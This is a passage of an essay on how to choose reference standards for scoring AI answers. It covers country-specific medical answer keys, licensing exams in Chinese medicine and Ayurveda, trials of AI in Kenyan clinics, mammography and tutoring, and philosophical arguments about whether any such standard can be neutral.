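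An evaluator can pick a default country or give credit for asking. Wang and Suresh recommend that the system ask, or say at the start which country its answer covers, but they acknowledge that frequent questions would burden users. A simple calculation shows when asking is worth it. Suppose an answer for the right country is worth 1 to the user, an answer for the wrong country does harm *h*, and having to reply to a question costs *c*. If the system guesses the right country with probability *g*, it should ask when

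*c* < (1 − *g*)(1 + *h*)

If a guess has a 90% chance of being right and a wrong guess does no harm, asking is worthwhile only if the trouble it causes is less than a tenth of the value of a right answer. If a wrong guess does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, asking is worthwhile as long as the trouble is less than half that value.

In an emergency, a rubric should not require the system to establish the country before giving advice, because the delay may do too much harm and "Call an ambulance now" is good advice in most places. In the chest-pain case, six of the 54 answers told the patient to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but did not give the number 119. They lost all 9 points under the Japanese key, though partial credit would be fairer.

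For less urgent questions, a rubric could give full marks for asking which country the user is in or for naming the country the answer applies to. An answer that applies American rules without saying so would score lower even if the user turned out to be American, because the system had no good reason to assume they were.

### Exams in Chinese medicine and Ayurveda

Some answer keys come from a medical tradition's own licensing exams. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 38,279 multiple-choice questions from licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine, then gave some of them to 101 licensed practitioners and all of them to 29 small and mid-sized models. *TCM-Eval* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also drew on national licensing exams and had experts in the tradition validate the questions.

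India's equivalent is part of *BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025), which covers law, finance, agriculture and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. Its questions and answer keys come from government and professional exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 76% on law and 60% on Ayurveda, with 63% on the Ayurveda questions in English and 55% on those in Hindi. Some of the gap between languages may come from differences in the questions. *AyurParam* (2025), which presents a small model trained for Ayurveda, reports that the section has 9,348 questions in English and only 5,615 in Hindi.

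All these scores measure whether a model knows what the tradition teaches, so a high score is no evidence that the treatments work. A historian can know that an eighteenth-century doctor would have bled a patient with a fever and still not believe that bleeding helped.

Even within one tradition, practitioners and the exam key can differ on what it teaches. In TCMQA, three practitioners independently answered each of 4,801 questions, and their majority vote matched the exam key only 64.9% of the time. The best model on those questions, Qwen2-7B, matched the key 86.7% of the time. It did just as well (87.3%) on the 616 questions that all three practitioners got wrong, so it seems to have learned the exam literature rather than what practitioners remember.

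The practitioners may have been careless, since they spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each question. Differences in jurisdiction may also partly explain why they scored lowest on regulation (50.9%) and highest on diagnosis (73.0%). The labels on the annotation platform were in traditional Chinese characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not on the mainland. If the exams came from the mainland, some practitioners may have been tested on rules they had never worked under.

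An evaluator can ask separately what a tradition teaches and what the evidence supports. Acupuncturists use a point on the inner forearm called Neiguan, or PC6, for nausea. In a 2015 Cochrane review, Anna Lee and colleagues found low-quality evidence that stimulating it reduces nausea after surgery more than a sham treatment does.

| Question | Reference standard | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
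| Which point would an examiner in Chinese medicine expect for nausea? | Licensing exam | Neiguan |
| How does the tradition explain its effect? | Classical texts | It regulates the flow of qi, or vital energy |
| Does stimulating it reduce nausea after surgery? | Controlled trials | Probably, but the evidence is of low quality |

A model can get all three right without contradicting itself, because "the exam expects Neiguan" and "Neiguan works" are different claims. Evidence for the treatment does not confirm the traditional explanation, which would need separate support.

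Scores for the tradition and for the evidence should also be reported separately. Suppose one model gets 85% on the tradition and 40% on the evidence, and another gets the reverse. Both average 62.5%, but a patient using the first is far more likely to be told that an untested remedy works. Adding "according to the licensing exam" to each question would also help. TCMQA limited answers to a few words, which left no room to pick the expected option and also express doubt about the treatment.

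Patients do not always make clear which question they mean. Huang and colleagues note that people ask chatbots what their practitioner's prescription means, and answering accurately requires knowledge of the tradition. Someone who asks what to take for a headache has not chosen a tradition and mainly needs to know what works and what is safe. In one HealthBench case, a user wants a yes or no on whether an unknown herbal mix definitely cures migraines, and the answer should not depend on where the user lives. The original wording and points were inconsistent, and the Japanese physicians settled on 10 points for saying that the mix cannot definitely cure migraines.

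### Local errors, dissenters and missing communities

A local answer key can repeat a local mistake, such as the outdated statement about JAK inhibitors in the German rheumatology guideline. Naming the authority makes clear what the score measures, but an answer that repeats the mistake could still harm a patient. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using the local authority only for what it is entitled to decide, and scoring claims about causes and effects against the research. Many criteria combine both kinds of claim and should be split. For example, "Recommends drug X, which is safe in pregnancy" contains a local fact about which drug is available and a general one about its safety.

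Some people also reject their country's national authority. ClinConsensus partly allows for this with a criterion on respecting a patient's religious or cultural needs, and gives the example of Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. The patient's refusal changes which treatment plan is acceptable, but a good answer can accommodate it and still state the risk of refusing plainly.

That approach covers people who accept the medical facts but want something different. It helps less with a patient who trusts an Ayurvedic practitioner over a cardiologist, because the practitioner and the cardiologist disagree about what works. As with any tradition, an evaluator could write a second key for what the practitioner would advise, but should not use it to decide whether the advice lowers blood pressure.

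So far, which communities get an answer key has depended largely on who can pay. JHealthBench-L took about 80 hours of physicians' time and 860,000 yen in fees for its 79 cases, and ClinConsensus cost about 1.6 million yuan. Japan and China both have large health systems and active AI industries. In HealMed, models lost an average of 15 percentage points in Swahili and 29 in Zulu compared with English, far more than in Japanese or Chinese. Swahili and Zulu speakers probably need local testing more, and a poor score on a translated test can't show which local rules a model gets wrong.

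The Japanese method makes it more affordable to cover more countries, because a language model does most of the drafting and each case takes about an hour of physicians' time. Local doctors still have to check the drafts against published local guidance, and both the doctors and the guidance are scarcer in some of the countries that have no key. Funders could start with the questions where an answer written for another country would do the most harm, such as those about emergency numbers, drug availability and where to get urgent care. They would also have to pay for updates. For example, some criteria in JHealthBench-L depend on the 2025 hypertension guideline and on Japan's vaccination policy for the 2026 financial year, and will need checking whenever either changes.

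## Using real outcomes to settle disagreement

An answer key written for Japan or China still depends on what that country's doctors recommend. Evaluators can sometimes check answers against what happened afterwards instead, such as whether a biopsy found cancer, whether the patient recovered, or whether a pupil could later solve similar problems alone.

Real outcomes can settle only disputes about facts and effects. A trial can show whether treating people with a blood pressure of 134/84 prevents strokes, but no follow-up study can show whether that reading should be called "hypertension".

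*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* uses a standard of this kind for 257,671 Danish mammograms. The researchers counted a woman as having breast cancer if a laboratory had confirmed it from tissue, and as healthy if she stayed free of cancer for 24 months. Human judgement still affected the result, because the researchers ran the AI on old images, after radiologists had already decided which women to call back for further tests. If the AI spotted a small tumour that the radiologists had missed, its warning counted as a false alarm unless the cancer was diagnosed within 24 months.

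### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), six family physicians scored answers to 507 written cases from Kenya without knowing who or what had written each answer. Kenyan doctors' answers averaged 2.86 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines, while those from five AI models averaged 4.25 to 4.72. Most of the doctors had less than a year's experience, and the researchers called for tests with real patients.

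Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, tested AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have about three years of training instead of a medical degree. AI Consult checks the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning, but the clinician makes every decision.

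*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports the earlier study, in which Penda gave the assistant to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. OpenAI paid for the study, and staff of OpenAI and Penda wrote it up. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later cluster-randomised trial, in which the researchers randomised clinicians rather than individual patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe the two studies as tests of essentially the same system.

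| | Quality study, early 2025 | Trial, April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,347 patients in the main analysis, 103 clinicians |
| Quality as physicians judged it | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI (5,666 visits rated) | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high with AI (2,000 visits rated) |
| Patients' health | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days with AI, 4.3% without (p = 0.23) | Treatment failure within 14 days in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without (p = 0.13 after adjustment) |

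The physicians who looked for errors in the earlier study saw only the written record and did not know which clinicians had the AI. They agreed poorly on whether a visit contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so the low agreement is no reason to dismiss the result. It would be a bigger problem if the reviewers shared a preference for fuller notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the AI wrote about 600 characters per visit and the others about 490, so some of the errors the AI appeared to prevent may have been failures to write something down.

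In the trial's main result, treatment failure was slightly more common with the AI before adjustment, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 in the AI's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment had such a large effect because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the AI and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Adjusting for this is right, but the change in direction shows that the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

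### Why better plans may not have shown up in patients' health

One explanation is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Suppose the AI actually reduced failures by 13%, the same proportion as treatment errors in the earlier study. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

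1.5 × 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician, and 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. With *p*₁ = 2% and *p*₂ = 1.74%, the required sample size is about 64,000 patients per group, or 14 times as many as the trial had. At its actual size, the trial had about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

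Another possibility is that many of the errors physicians notice have little effect on recovery. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI. Yet about 96% of the patients in that group who answered a follow-up call said they felt better. Most probably had illnesses that pass whatever the clinician does. The errors can still do harm. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, can contribute to drug resistance without slowing the patient's recovery.

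The outcome may also have been too coarse. "Treatment failure" included returning with the same symptoms, going to hospital unexpectedly, a missed diagnosis and death, and each patient counted once whatever had happened. Fourteen days is too short to see much benefit from better treatment of high blood pressure or diabetes. A panel of six physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, decided which events qualified, so even this outcome depended partly on expert judgement.

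Clinicians also often ignored the advice. In 1,000 reviewed cases with a red warning, they followed it fully in 19.5% and not at all in 23.2%, though the panel considered 92% of the warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice, which may be smaller than the effect of following it.

The most certain of these explanations is that the trial had too few patients, which follows from simple arithmetic. The two studies do not contradict each other, because a 13% reduction lies well within the trial's confidence interval. If a trial with over 100,000 patients still found no effect, a weak link between rated quality and short-term health would become much more likely. Until then, "improves treatment plans" and "improves patients' health" should be treated as separate claims.

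Patients' behaviour can be a misleading outcome. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought care outside Penda after receiving medicines that a physician judged inappropriate, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been more satisfied when they got the medicine they wanted. An evaluator who treated outside visits as a sign of bad care could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

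### Cancers found between screenings

Breast screening has a more specific outcome, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening that missed them and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If AI helps radiologists find dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. In one group, AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms and determined whether one or two radiologists read each one. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

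| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just within that limit. The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

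The higher sensitivity looks like stronger evidence, but overdiagnosis complicates it. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Estimates of how common it is in breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Sensitivity here is

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

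Finding more harmless cancers therefore raises sensitivity. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If all the extra cancers had been harmless and the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%, even though finding them would have helped no one.

The actual results are more encouraging than that, because there were somewhat fewer interval cancers, including fewer invasive ones (75 compared with 89). But screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 might have caused trouble after the two-year follow-up, and some may have been harmless. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

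*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the trial's interim analysis of 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. About half of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Many in-situ cancers never become dangerous, but doctors usually treat them because they cannot tell which ones will.

Suppose one radiologist calls a mammogram suspicious, another calls it normal, and a biopsy finds a small in-situ cancer. The first radiologist was right about the tissue. Whether finding the cancer helped the woman depends on what it would have done if nobody had found it, and treatment makes that impossible to observe.

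Longer follow-up of whole groups helps distinguish overdiagnosis from early detection. *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis*, a modelling study of Dutch screening, estimates that 27.0% of in-situ cancers found at screening appear overdiagnosed after two years of follow-up, but only 19.6% after 25 years. The difference is cancers that screening found long before they would have caused symptoms. Breast cancer deaths would be an even better measure, but *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* found no direct evidence so far that AI in screening improves survival.

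### What pupils can do without the AI

In education, outcomes can reverse the verdict of an earlier score. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025, tested GPT-4 in a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took a test without help. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the pupils without AI:

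| Help during practice | Practice problems solved | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower score |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

An evaluator who looked only at practice scores would have recommended either chatbot over working alone. Asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake, because those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

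A newer trial had a better result. Contractor and Reyes (2026, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. About half could use AI. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken immediately afterwards without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though the evidence for this gain is weaker (p = 0.07).

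The delayed test is still more trustworthy, because nobody broke the rules on it. On the first test, students who had been allowed AI broke the rules more often than the others, which may account for about a fifth of their lead.

How the students used AI seems to have mattered. Those who had it write for them produced essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. Only about seven students used AI this way, and they had chosen to, so experiments that steer students towards a particular use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, steering students towards uses that made them do more of the thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

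These experiments help with teachers' disagreement over whether an AI tutor should withhold the answer. On the evidence so far, withholding it often leads to more learning than giving it, but the Turkish pupils who received only hints did no better than those who worked alone.

The American trial also fixed the time available for study, and nearly all the students used most of it, whereas pupils at home can finish early and stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time spent on problems and the knowledge gained from them. The study was not an experiment, so other changes over the same period could have contributed.

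### Why most answer keys will still need an authority

Outcomes usually arrive too late to help someone choose a model. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in April 2021, and its results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which was well out of date by the time the trial was published.

A single patient's outcome is also weak evidence of whether the advice was right. Suppose 98% of patients recover with the right treatment and 96% with the wrong one. A recovery multiplies the odds that the treatment was right by 0.98 ÷ 0.96, or about 1.02. Even a failure to recover only doubles the odds that it was wrong. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have done with the other treatment, so researchers must compare large groups, and they cannot run a trial for each of the thousands of entries in an answer key.

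A more practical use of outcomes is to check whether the reference standard predicts them. If patients whose treatment plans score well on a rubric recover no more often than similar patients whose plans score badly, the rubric is a poor guide to their health, even if many experts approved it. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release both the physicians' ratings and the outcomes for the 2,000 visits they reviewed. At a failure rate of about 2%, those visits would include about 40 treatment failures, so a convincing check would need many more rated visits.

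Someone also has to choose the outcomes and decide how much each one counts. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, a study of screening without AI, estimates that screening diagnoses 1.25 women with a harmless cancer for each breast cancer death it prevents. Better data could make that figure more precise, but it would not determine how many unnecessary diagnoses are acceptable to prevent one death.

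## Whether any choice can be neutral between communities

People who trust different authorities will often disagree about how much each outcome matters. An evaluator might therefore look for a reference standard that favours no community, but whether one exists depends on what "favouring" means.

### Three kinds of neutrality

A choice of reference standard can be neutral in at least three ways:

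- in procedure: the evaluator applies the same rule to every community's authorities
- in effect: no community's views score worse than another's
- in justification: every community accepts the evaluator's reasons for the rule

A rule for choosing the reference standard can treat two communities identically and still favor one in the results. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 questions about treating common illnesses and bases each correct answer on the latest review of controlled trials. One model answers as most hospital doctors would, and another as most Ayurvedic practitioners would. They agree on 80 questions, and the reviews support them on all 80. On the other 20, the reviews support the doctors 17 times and the practitioners three times, so the first model scores 97 and the second scores 83.

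The evaluator could equalise the scores by accepting either answer on the 20 disputed questions. Both models would then get 100, even if one accepted answer was that a patient should replace blood-pressure tablets with an untested herb. Dropping the 20 questions would also equalise the scores, but the test would no longer cover anything the two groups disagree about.

Whether a standard based on trials can be justified neutrally depends on what practitioners think of trials. If they run trials of their own remedies, they already accept the standard, so they can dispute particular results but not the use of trials. Practitioners who believe that classical texts settle whether a remedy works have no such reason to accept it.

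Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, discuss neutrality of consequences, intent and justification. They object that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a decision or be certain of the intent behind it. The objection about consequences is weaker for test scores, because anyone with the models' answers can calculate how an answer key affects the scores. It still applies to the effects on people who later rely on the models.

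Counting everyone's opinion equally does not guarantee a fair result either. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A, so 50% prefer it overall. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall figure but misrepresents both groups.

Munir and colleagues draw a similar contrast between two Sanskrit terms, *niti* (fairness through uniform rules) and *nyaya* (the removal of actual injustice). They argue that pursuing *niti* in data labelling undermines *nyaya*. The example of the herb suggests that equal scores can also leave patients worse off.

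### The argument against neutrality

The case against neutrality in justification has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When authorities disagree, an evaluator needs a rule for ranking them in order to score answers.
2. The rule depends on a standard of good evidence, such as "controlled trials count for more than tradition".
3. Some communities dispute that standard.
4. Any defence of the standard relies on the standard itself.
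5. Therefore, no evaluator can defend the rule with reasons that every community accepts.

An evaluator can avoid ranking authorities by leaving out disputed questions only if an objection from anyone is enough to exclude a question, and few questions will remain under that standard. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a rule for whose objections count, and that rule ranks authorities.

The premise about circular defences comes from an ancient puzzle, which Chisholm (1982) explains in *The Problem of the Criterion* using a pile of apples. We can sort the good apples from the bad because we already know how good apples look and taste. To sort true beliefs from false ones, we need a reliable method. But to find out whether a method is reliable, we have to check that it picks out true beliefs, so we must already know some.

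Chisholm describes three responses. A sceptic concludes that we cannot know anything. A "methodist" starts with a general method and accepts whatever beliefs it supports. A "particularist" starts with beliefs that seem plainly true and looks for methods that support them.

An evaluator who counted only randomised trials as evidence would be a methodist. She would have to delete "smoking causes lung cancer" from the answer key, because no trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking. Most evaluators would keep the entry and change the rule, as a particularist would. Chisholm also prefers particularism. He thinks that starting with a sweeping method is arbitrary, and that the best-known example, accepting only what we can derive from sense experience, rejects good beliefs along with bad ones.

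He admits that this does not solve the puzzle. *The Problem of the Criterion*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that each of the three responses begins with an assumption that the other two reject. The sceptic's assumption is that neither beliefs nor methods can come first. The article also describes a compromise, reflective equilibrium, in which we start with both and revise either when they conflict.

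Careful evaluators probably do something like this already. An evaluator who had always copied official health pages might drop that rule after seeing what it implied about vaccines and autism. The resulting answer key will be easy to defend only to people who share most of her starting points.

### Disagreements without common ground

Fogelin (2005) argues in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, that people can settle a dispute by argument only if they share many beliefs and a procedure for resolving disagreements. If two baseball fans disagree about whether Rod Carew or George Brett hit more triples last year, they can look it up in the record book, which works as their reference standard because both accept it. Either fan could show that the book contains a mistake, but if one distrusted record books in general, the other would have no way to settle the question.

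A deep disagreement, in Fogelin's sense, comes from a clash between basic principles that people normally take for granted. Both sides may be consistent, unbiased and well informed. In his example, abortion, opponents can agree about when a fetus's heartbeat begins and about the sanctity of human life, yet disagree about whether a fetus is a person. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such a dispute. An answer key can report what a country's law allows without taking a side, but any answer it gives on whether a fetus is a person takes one.

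Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two readings of this pessimism: either basic principles by their nature rule out rational argument, or the two sides simply lack common ground. The second reading is more hopeful, because people can sometimes find or build common ground.

Fogelin does not claim that deep disagreements are common, and he notes that a dispute can be heated without being deep. The dispute about vaccines and autism seems to be heated but not deep. Even the US health department appealed to studies when it defended the CDC's rewritten page, so both sides at least profess to accept the same kind of evidence. The premise that communities dispute the standard of evidence is therefore true of fewer disputes than it might seem.

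A community can be unreliable on one subject and reliable on another. Fogelin imagines a man who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because the Second Coming is near, but is an expert on short-term leases. Similarly, an evaluator could trust a religious community's account of its own dietary rules but not its account of the age of the earth.

### How sure an evaluator has to be

Communities that agree on what counts as evidence may still want different answer keys, because they fear different mistakes. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch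 of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether the key should list a herbal tea as safe in pregnancy. Listing an unsafe tea as safe does harm *H*, and failing to list a safe one does harm *W*. If the tea is safe with probability *p*, listing it is expected to do less harm when (1 − *p*)*H* is smaller than *pW*, which means

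*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *W*)

A community that considers listing an unsafe tea as safe four times as bad as leaving out a safe one needs the probability that the tea is safe to be above 80% before listing it. A community that considers it 49 times as bad needs a probability above 98%. If the evidence gives a probability of 95%, the first community should list the tea and the second should not, even though they agree on the evidence.

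Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists, as scientists, neither accept nor reject hypotheses. On this view, the key could list "95% likely to be safe" and let each community decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this kind of objection and answered that anyone who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%.

Rudner is right that assigning a probability also involves a value judgment, but less depends on that judgment. Mistaking 94% for 95% usually matters far less than mistaking "unsafe" for "safe", or the reverse. Putting probabilities in the answer key therefore makes it less dependent on any community's values, as long as the evidence behind the probabilities is sound.

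Values can affect that evidence too. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas describes a study of rats given dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published it in 1978, including a count of liver tumours in the female rats. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three examinations gave different results. The seven pathologists had new classification rules meant to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and had to decide by majority vote.

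A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will probably miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. One who calls them all cancerous will raise some false alarms, and companies may pay for unnecessary controls. Concealing which rats got dioxin would usually reduce this problem, but the pathologists could see signs of liver poisoning in the slides from the two higher doses, where most of the borderline growths were.

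Physicians who grade AI answers also have to judge borderline cases. For example, a reply might mention chest pain as a warning sign but not stress how urgent it is. A grader who worries about missed heart attacks may fail it, while one who worries about crowded emergency departments may pass it. The evaluator could tell graders which mistake to avoid and publish that instruction. This would follow Rudner's advice that researchers be precise about their value judgements.

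Douglas holds that such values may influence how much evidence is enough, but are not evidence themselves. A community that especially fears side effects can reasonably ask for stronger proof that a vaccine is safe, but its fear is not evidence that vaccines cause autism.

### Why a choice that is not neutral need not be arbitrary

If nobody can defend a standard of evidence without relying on that same standard, it may seem that no standard is more correct than any other. Kusch's *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism* quotes a definition of this view from Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), which argues against it. A central example in Boghossian's book is Galileo's dispute with Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the earth moves. Galileo relied on what he saw through his telescope, while Bellarmine gave great weight to scripture.

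In *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, MacFarlane sets out Boghossian's reply, which starts from how much Bellarmine and Galileo had in common. Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible, expected its text to be the same the next day, and drew logical conclusions from it. If he accepted observation, induction and deduction, the question was whether ordinary evidence showed that scripture was reliable about the heavens.

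MacFarlane thinks this reply is too quick. Principles such as "trust your eyes" have exceptions, and people have to balance them against other principles. Someone could consistently give scripture some independent weight when balancing them. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021) also challenge Boghossian's interpretation of the dispute.

MacFarlane suggests that what we are justified in believing may depend on how probable we thought it beforehand. Suppose Galileo starts with even odds that the earth moves, and Bellarmine starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against. They agree that a certain observation is 50 times as likely on a moving earth as on a still one. After one such observation, Galileo's odds are 50 to 1 in favour and Bellarmine's are 20 to 1 against. After three independent observations of this kind, Bellarmine's odds are 125 to 1 in favour.

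Galileo and Bellarmine can start far apart and still converge, as long as they agree on how likely each observation would be if the earth moved and if it did not. If Bellarmine thought the telescope would show the same thing either way, no number of observations through it would change his mind. An evaluator could therefore ask rival authorities to say in advance what they expect to happen and what would count against their views.

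Authorities can build track records by making predictions that others can check. Boghossian argues that an alternative way of judging evidence needs an impressive track record before it seriously challenges our own. A cardiologist and an Ayurvedic practitioner could each predict the average blood pressure of 200 patients after three months of their treatment. Both can check the results with a blood-pressure monitor without accepting the other's theory. But this comparison works only for outcomes that both consider important. If the practitioner is mainly trying to restore a balance between bodily energies, an accurate prediction about blood pressure will not settle which treatment is better.

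Boghossian also argues that we may rely on our basic principles by default unless a serious alternative challenges them, because otherwise we could hardly justify any belief. An evaluator who prefers trials to expert opinion can also give a reason that many communities would recognise. In 1989, for example, a trial found that drugs doctors were giving after heart attacks to prevent dangerous heart rhythms increased deaths. This won't persuade someone who rejects trials altogether, but it shows that the evaluator's preference is not arbitrary.

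Relativism would also deprive communities of a way to complain. Boghossian points out that if the powerful cannot criticise the oppressed because each group has its own standards, the oppressed cannot criticise the powerful either. The Kenyan researchers who objected that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases presumably meant that it should cover them, not just that Kenyans and Americans have different standards. In a later reply to critics, Boghossian adds that it is hard to be a relativist about the standards themselves. For example, someone who says that every community should follow its own standard seems to propose one rule for everybody.

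An evaluator cannot justify a reference standard with reasons that every possible community would accept, so no choice is completely neutral. Some reasons, though, will be acceptable to many more communities than others.

### Wikipedia's due weight

Wikipedia requires its articles to take a neutral point of view, which means representing "all the significant views that have been published by reliable sources" in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors call this due weight. An answer key based on due weight would reward a model for presenting a majority view as the majority view, mentioning a substantial minority view, and leaving out claims that hardly any reliable source supports.

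Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger objects that this makes neutrality depend on an earlier decision about which sources are reliable. In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, he argues that the current policy favours globalist, academic, secular and progressive views. He complains, for example, that the article on Yahweh presents the views of secular scholars and ignores those of religious ones. He prefers the 2002 policy, under which an article should not even imply that one side of a dispute is correct.

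Sanger is campaigning for a change and chose his own examples, so they cannot show how common bias is across Wikipedia. But he is right that due weight excludes communities whose sources the editors consider unreliable. His own proposal does not avoid this problem, because he accepts that there are too many cranks for Wikipedia to include every view, and someone would still have to decide which views are significant. And if vaccines and autism counted as a political controversy, his rule would prevent editors from telling parents that vaccines do not cause autism.

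### Agreement between opposing groups

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, depends on agreement between people who usually disagree. Users write notes that add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. In 2022 Stefan Wojcik and colleagues described the basic method, which predicts each rating as follows:

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

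The software infers people's viewpoints from patterns in their ratings, not from questions about their politics. The formula attributes support for a note to the note's slant if only people with one viewpoint like it, and to its helpfulness if people with opposing viewpoints do. X shows the note to everyone only if its helpfulness is high enough.

Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other. All 80 approve of one note and none of the 20 do, so it has 80% approval. In each camp, 70% approve of a second note. A majority vote would favour the first note. Giving the two camps equal weight, which is roughly what the formula does, reduces the first note's approval to 50% and leaves the second's at 70%.

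An evaluator could use the same approach to choose entries for an answer key. The key would be hard to dismiss as partisan, but it would leave out any true answer that one camp rejects, and it could include a mistake that both camps make. It would also do little for a small community outside the main political divide. Suppose 100 raters include 48 from each of two large camps and four from a third community. An entry that 90% of each camp approves and all four of the other raters reject would still have 86% approval.

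### Tests that communities write

Communities can also write their own tests. Weval, a platform from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, lets anyone submit questions and describe in ordinary language what a good answer should contain. Automated graders then apply these criteria to many models. A group of midwives in Sri Lanka, for example, could test whether models give advice that fits local clinics, without waiting for an AI company to do it.

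This makes it easier for people outside large companies and universities to contribute, but they still need time, internet access and a language that the automated grader handles well. The people who write a test may not speak for their whole community. The midwives might leave out concerns that their patients would have raised. A group that believes vaccines cause autism can also write a test, so the platform has to decide whether to publish it and how prominently to display it.

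*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 benchmarks on cultural knowledge and values and found that they often treated a country as a single culture or an individual annotator as its representative. The paper recommends involving communities in designing and checking tests, recording where people disagree, and allowing more than one correct answer.

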